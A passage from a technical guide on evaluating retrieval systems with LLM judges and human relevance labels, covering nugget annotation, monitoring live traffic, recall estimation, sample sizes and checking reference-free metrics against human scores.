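| With model labels, two relevant examples per prompt | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Adding model labels to human labels helped on the Deep Learning tracks, but only when the prompt included human-labelled documents as examples. Relevant examples worked best, though examples picked at random, regardless of label, also beat human labels alone. On TREC-8, whose documents are much longer, adding model labels made results worse even with examples. Otero and Parapar report better results there when one model first turns the human labels into a written description of what counts as relevant and another model applies it. They also argue that having people label the top-ranked documents limits circularity. Their experiment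 did not test this, because the runs date from 1999 to 2020, before developers built LLM judges into retrievers.

Another option is to have people label only the cases where the model is unsure. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) describes a method by Takehi and colleagues that uses a few human labels to estimate how much to trust each of the model's grades. The human labels are essential because a model can be equally confident whether it is right or wrong, like the small judges on the Deep Learning tracks.

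### Who writes the nuggets

A model often drafts the list of nuggets and people then edit it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects that people who see a model's proposal first tend to approve it, and proposes the reverse order. An expert reads anonymous system answers in random order, highlights what matters or writes a short note, and marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then rephrases each item as a question and looks for it in all the answers.

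In the example from Dietz's prototype, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes the link to the fruit's popularity. The model turns this into a question about how rising demand contributed to crime. The tool then shows which answers contain a match, so the expert can revise the question if its wording is too narrow or too broad.

The "avoid" category covers errors, which ordinary recall ignores. If a passage wrongly blames a flood for the closure of the old bridge, an evaluator can list the flood as an error and penalise it. But the expert still works from what the systems produced, so if none of them mentions the ferry, nothing prompts the expert to add it. Reading passages from several different retrievers would help, as would searching the collection. Dietz reports no measurements, so the argument for this order rests on earlier research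 into how people defer to automated advice.

### Comparing two versions of one system

A judge that doesn't use reference answers is usually enough to choose between two settings of the same retriever. The retriever searches the same index and returns similar passages under both settings, so most of the judge's errors affect both scores equally and cancel out in the comparison.

Only questions on which the two versions return different lists can show which version is better. If the lists differ on 150 of 1,000 questions, a person should at least compare them for a random 50 of the 150, without knowing which version produced which list or what the judge decided. This side-by-side reading also shows evidence that only one version found. If the change alters passage length or adds a re-ranker related to the judge, the judge's errors may no longer cancel out, and the team should score both versions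 against references.

### Monitoring live traffic

New user questions don't come with gold answers, so monitoring has to rely mainly on reference-free scores. A change in the score is more informative than its level, but if the judge's average falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the retriever may have become worse, users may be asking harder questions, or the judge's provider may have updated the model.

A fixed set of questions with references helps separate these causes. If the retriever's score on the fixed set stays steady while the live score falls, the questions have probably changed. If the judge gives different scores to the same stored lists, the judge has changed. The team should also have people label a random sample of live questions. Ten per working day comes to about 200 a month, which is enough for an interval like the one in the worked example.

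### Entering a new domain without labels

A team can start at once with a reference-free judge, but that is also when the judge is most likely to lack the knowledge it needs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that judges trained on English Wikipedia questions ranked systems poorly in other languages (a tau of 0.33) and on computer code (0.28). Those judges were small models, and a current LLM should perform much better on both. It still lacks information about a company's internal products, however, and in the experiments with financial questions, judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves.

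The minimum check is for an expert to write gold answers for about 40 questions and compare the results with the judge's. With the disagreement rates from the worked example, 40 labels would give an interval of about ±0.13. That is enough to detect a badly wrong judge, but not to choose between two good retrievers. In the ARES tests on Natural Questions, tau for passage relevance was 0.44 with 100 labels and 0.89 with 300.

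### Searches where a missed document is costly

Lawyers and medical reviewers need to measure recall against relevance labels, because a judge that reads one list cannot estimate how many relevant documents are missing from it. The pool of documents to label needs to come from several kinds of retriever and from deeper searches.

A model can help label the pool, but people should check what it rejects. Saha and colleagues compared models' labels with those of people who had highlighted the relevant text in Wikipedia articles. The models struggled when only a short passage in a long document was relevant, and the larger, newer ones rejected too many documents. The same problem could arise in a legal search, where the evidence that matters may be a single clause in a long contract.

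People should also label a random sample of documents that no retriever returned. Even if none of them is relevant, the retrievers may have missed many relevant documents. With a sample of 300, up to 1% of the unreturned documents could still be relevant (with 95% confidence). In a collection of 100,000 documents, that would be about 1,000 missed documents. If the retrievers had found 500 relevant documents, their combined recall could be as low as a third.

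### Questions with no settled answer

For a disputed question, a list of nuggets that includes each position is fairer than a single gold answer. Question-derived coverage is a reasonable substitute if people review the sub-questions. Dietz's procedure suits this task because experts say what matters before a model generates any suggestions.

The minimum check is to have a second expert, preferably one who holds a different view, read the list and some of the retrieved passages, then add what is missing. If they add many items, the first list was too narrow to support a recall figure. Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence for each position, so someone still has to look at the sources.

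### Claiming a new best result

Showing that a system beats the best existing one requires fresh human labels on questions that neither system's developers have seen. Soboroff argues that a score from an LLM judge with no special knowledge of the test compares the system with that LLM, not with human performance. People should label all the top results of both systems, so that neither loses credit for relevant passages that were left out of an older labeling pool.

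The test also needs enough questions to detect a difference between the systems. If two systems differ by 0.02 on average and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.20, it takes about (1.96 × 0.20/0.02)² = 384 questions for a 95% interval around the average difference to exclude zero. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of questions people must label, if they label both systems' results and the team applies the formula to the difference between the systems' scores.

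### Checking a measure on local data

Before relying on a reference-free measure, a team should test it on the team's own questions with several systems. Brabant advises choosing systems similar to those the team will later compare, because the result depends on which systems are tested. People score each system's list against references without seeing the judge's scores. The team then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores for each question and averages these correlations. Calculating them separately prevents differences in question difficulty from making the judge seem better at assessing retrieval than it is.

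The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three retrievers answer an easy question and a hard one:

| Question | Human scores | Judge's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −1 |
| Hard | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1 |
| Both together | All six | All six | 0.86 |

The judge's scores correctly show which question is easy, but they rank the retrievers in the wrong order on both. With only two systems, the team can instead count how often the judge and the human scores favour the same list. Brabant cites two studies of other language tasks in which correlation within each input separated good metrics from bad ones better than correlation between system averages did.

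The next step is to run the evidence-removal test on the team's own lists, with the same controls, and count how often the judge's score falls when a fact is removed. If it falls in 40 of 50 cases, the detection rate is 80%, plus or minus about 11 points. The team should count facts the question asks for separately from facts it doesn't hint at, like the ferry, because a high detection rate on the first kind can hide a low one on the second.

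If the team adjusts the prompt or the cut-off during these tests, it should do so on half the questions and report results from the other half. It should also repeat the tests when it changes the judge or adopts a new kind of retriever. The team can test a new judge by reusing the human scores for any lists it has kept, but a new retriever's lists need new human scores.
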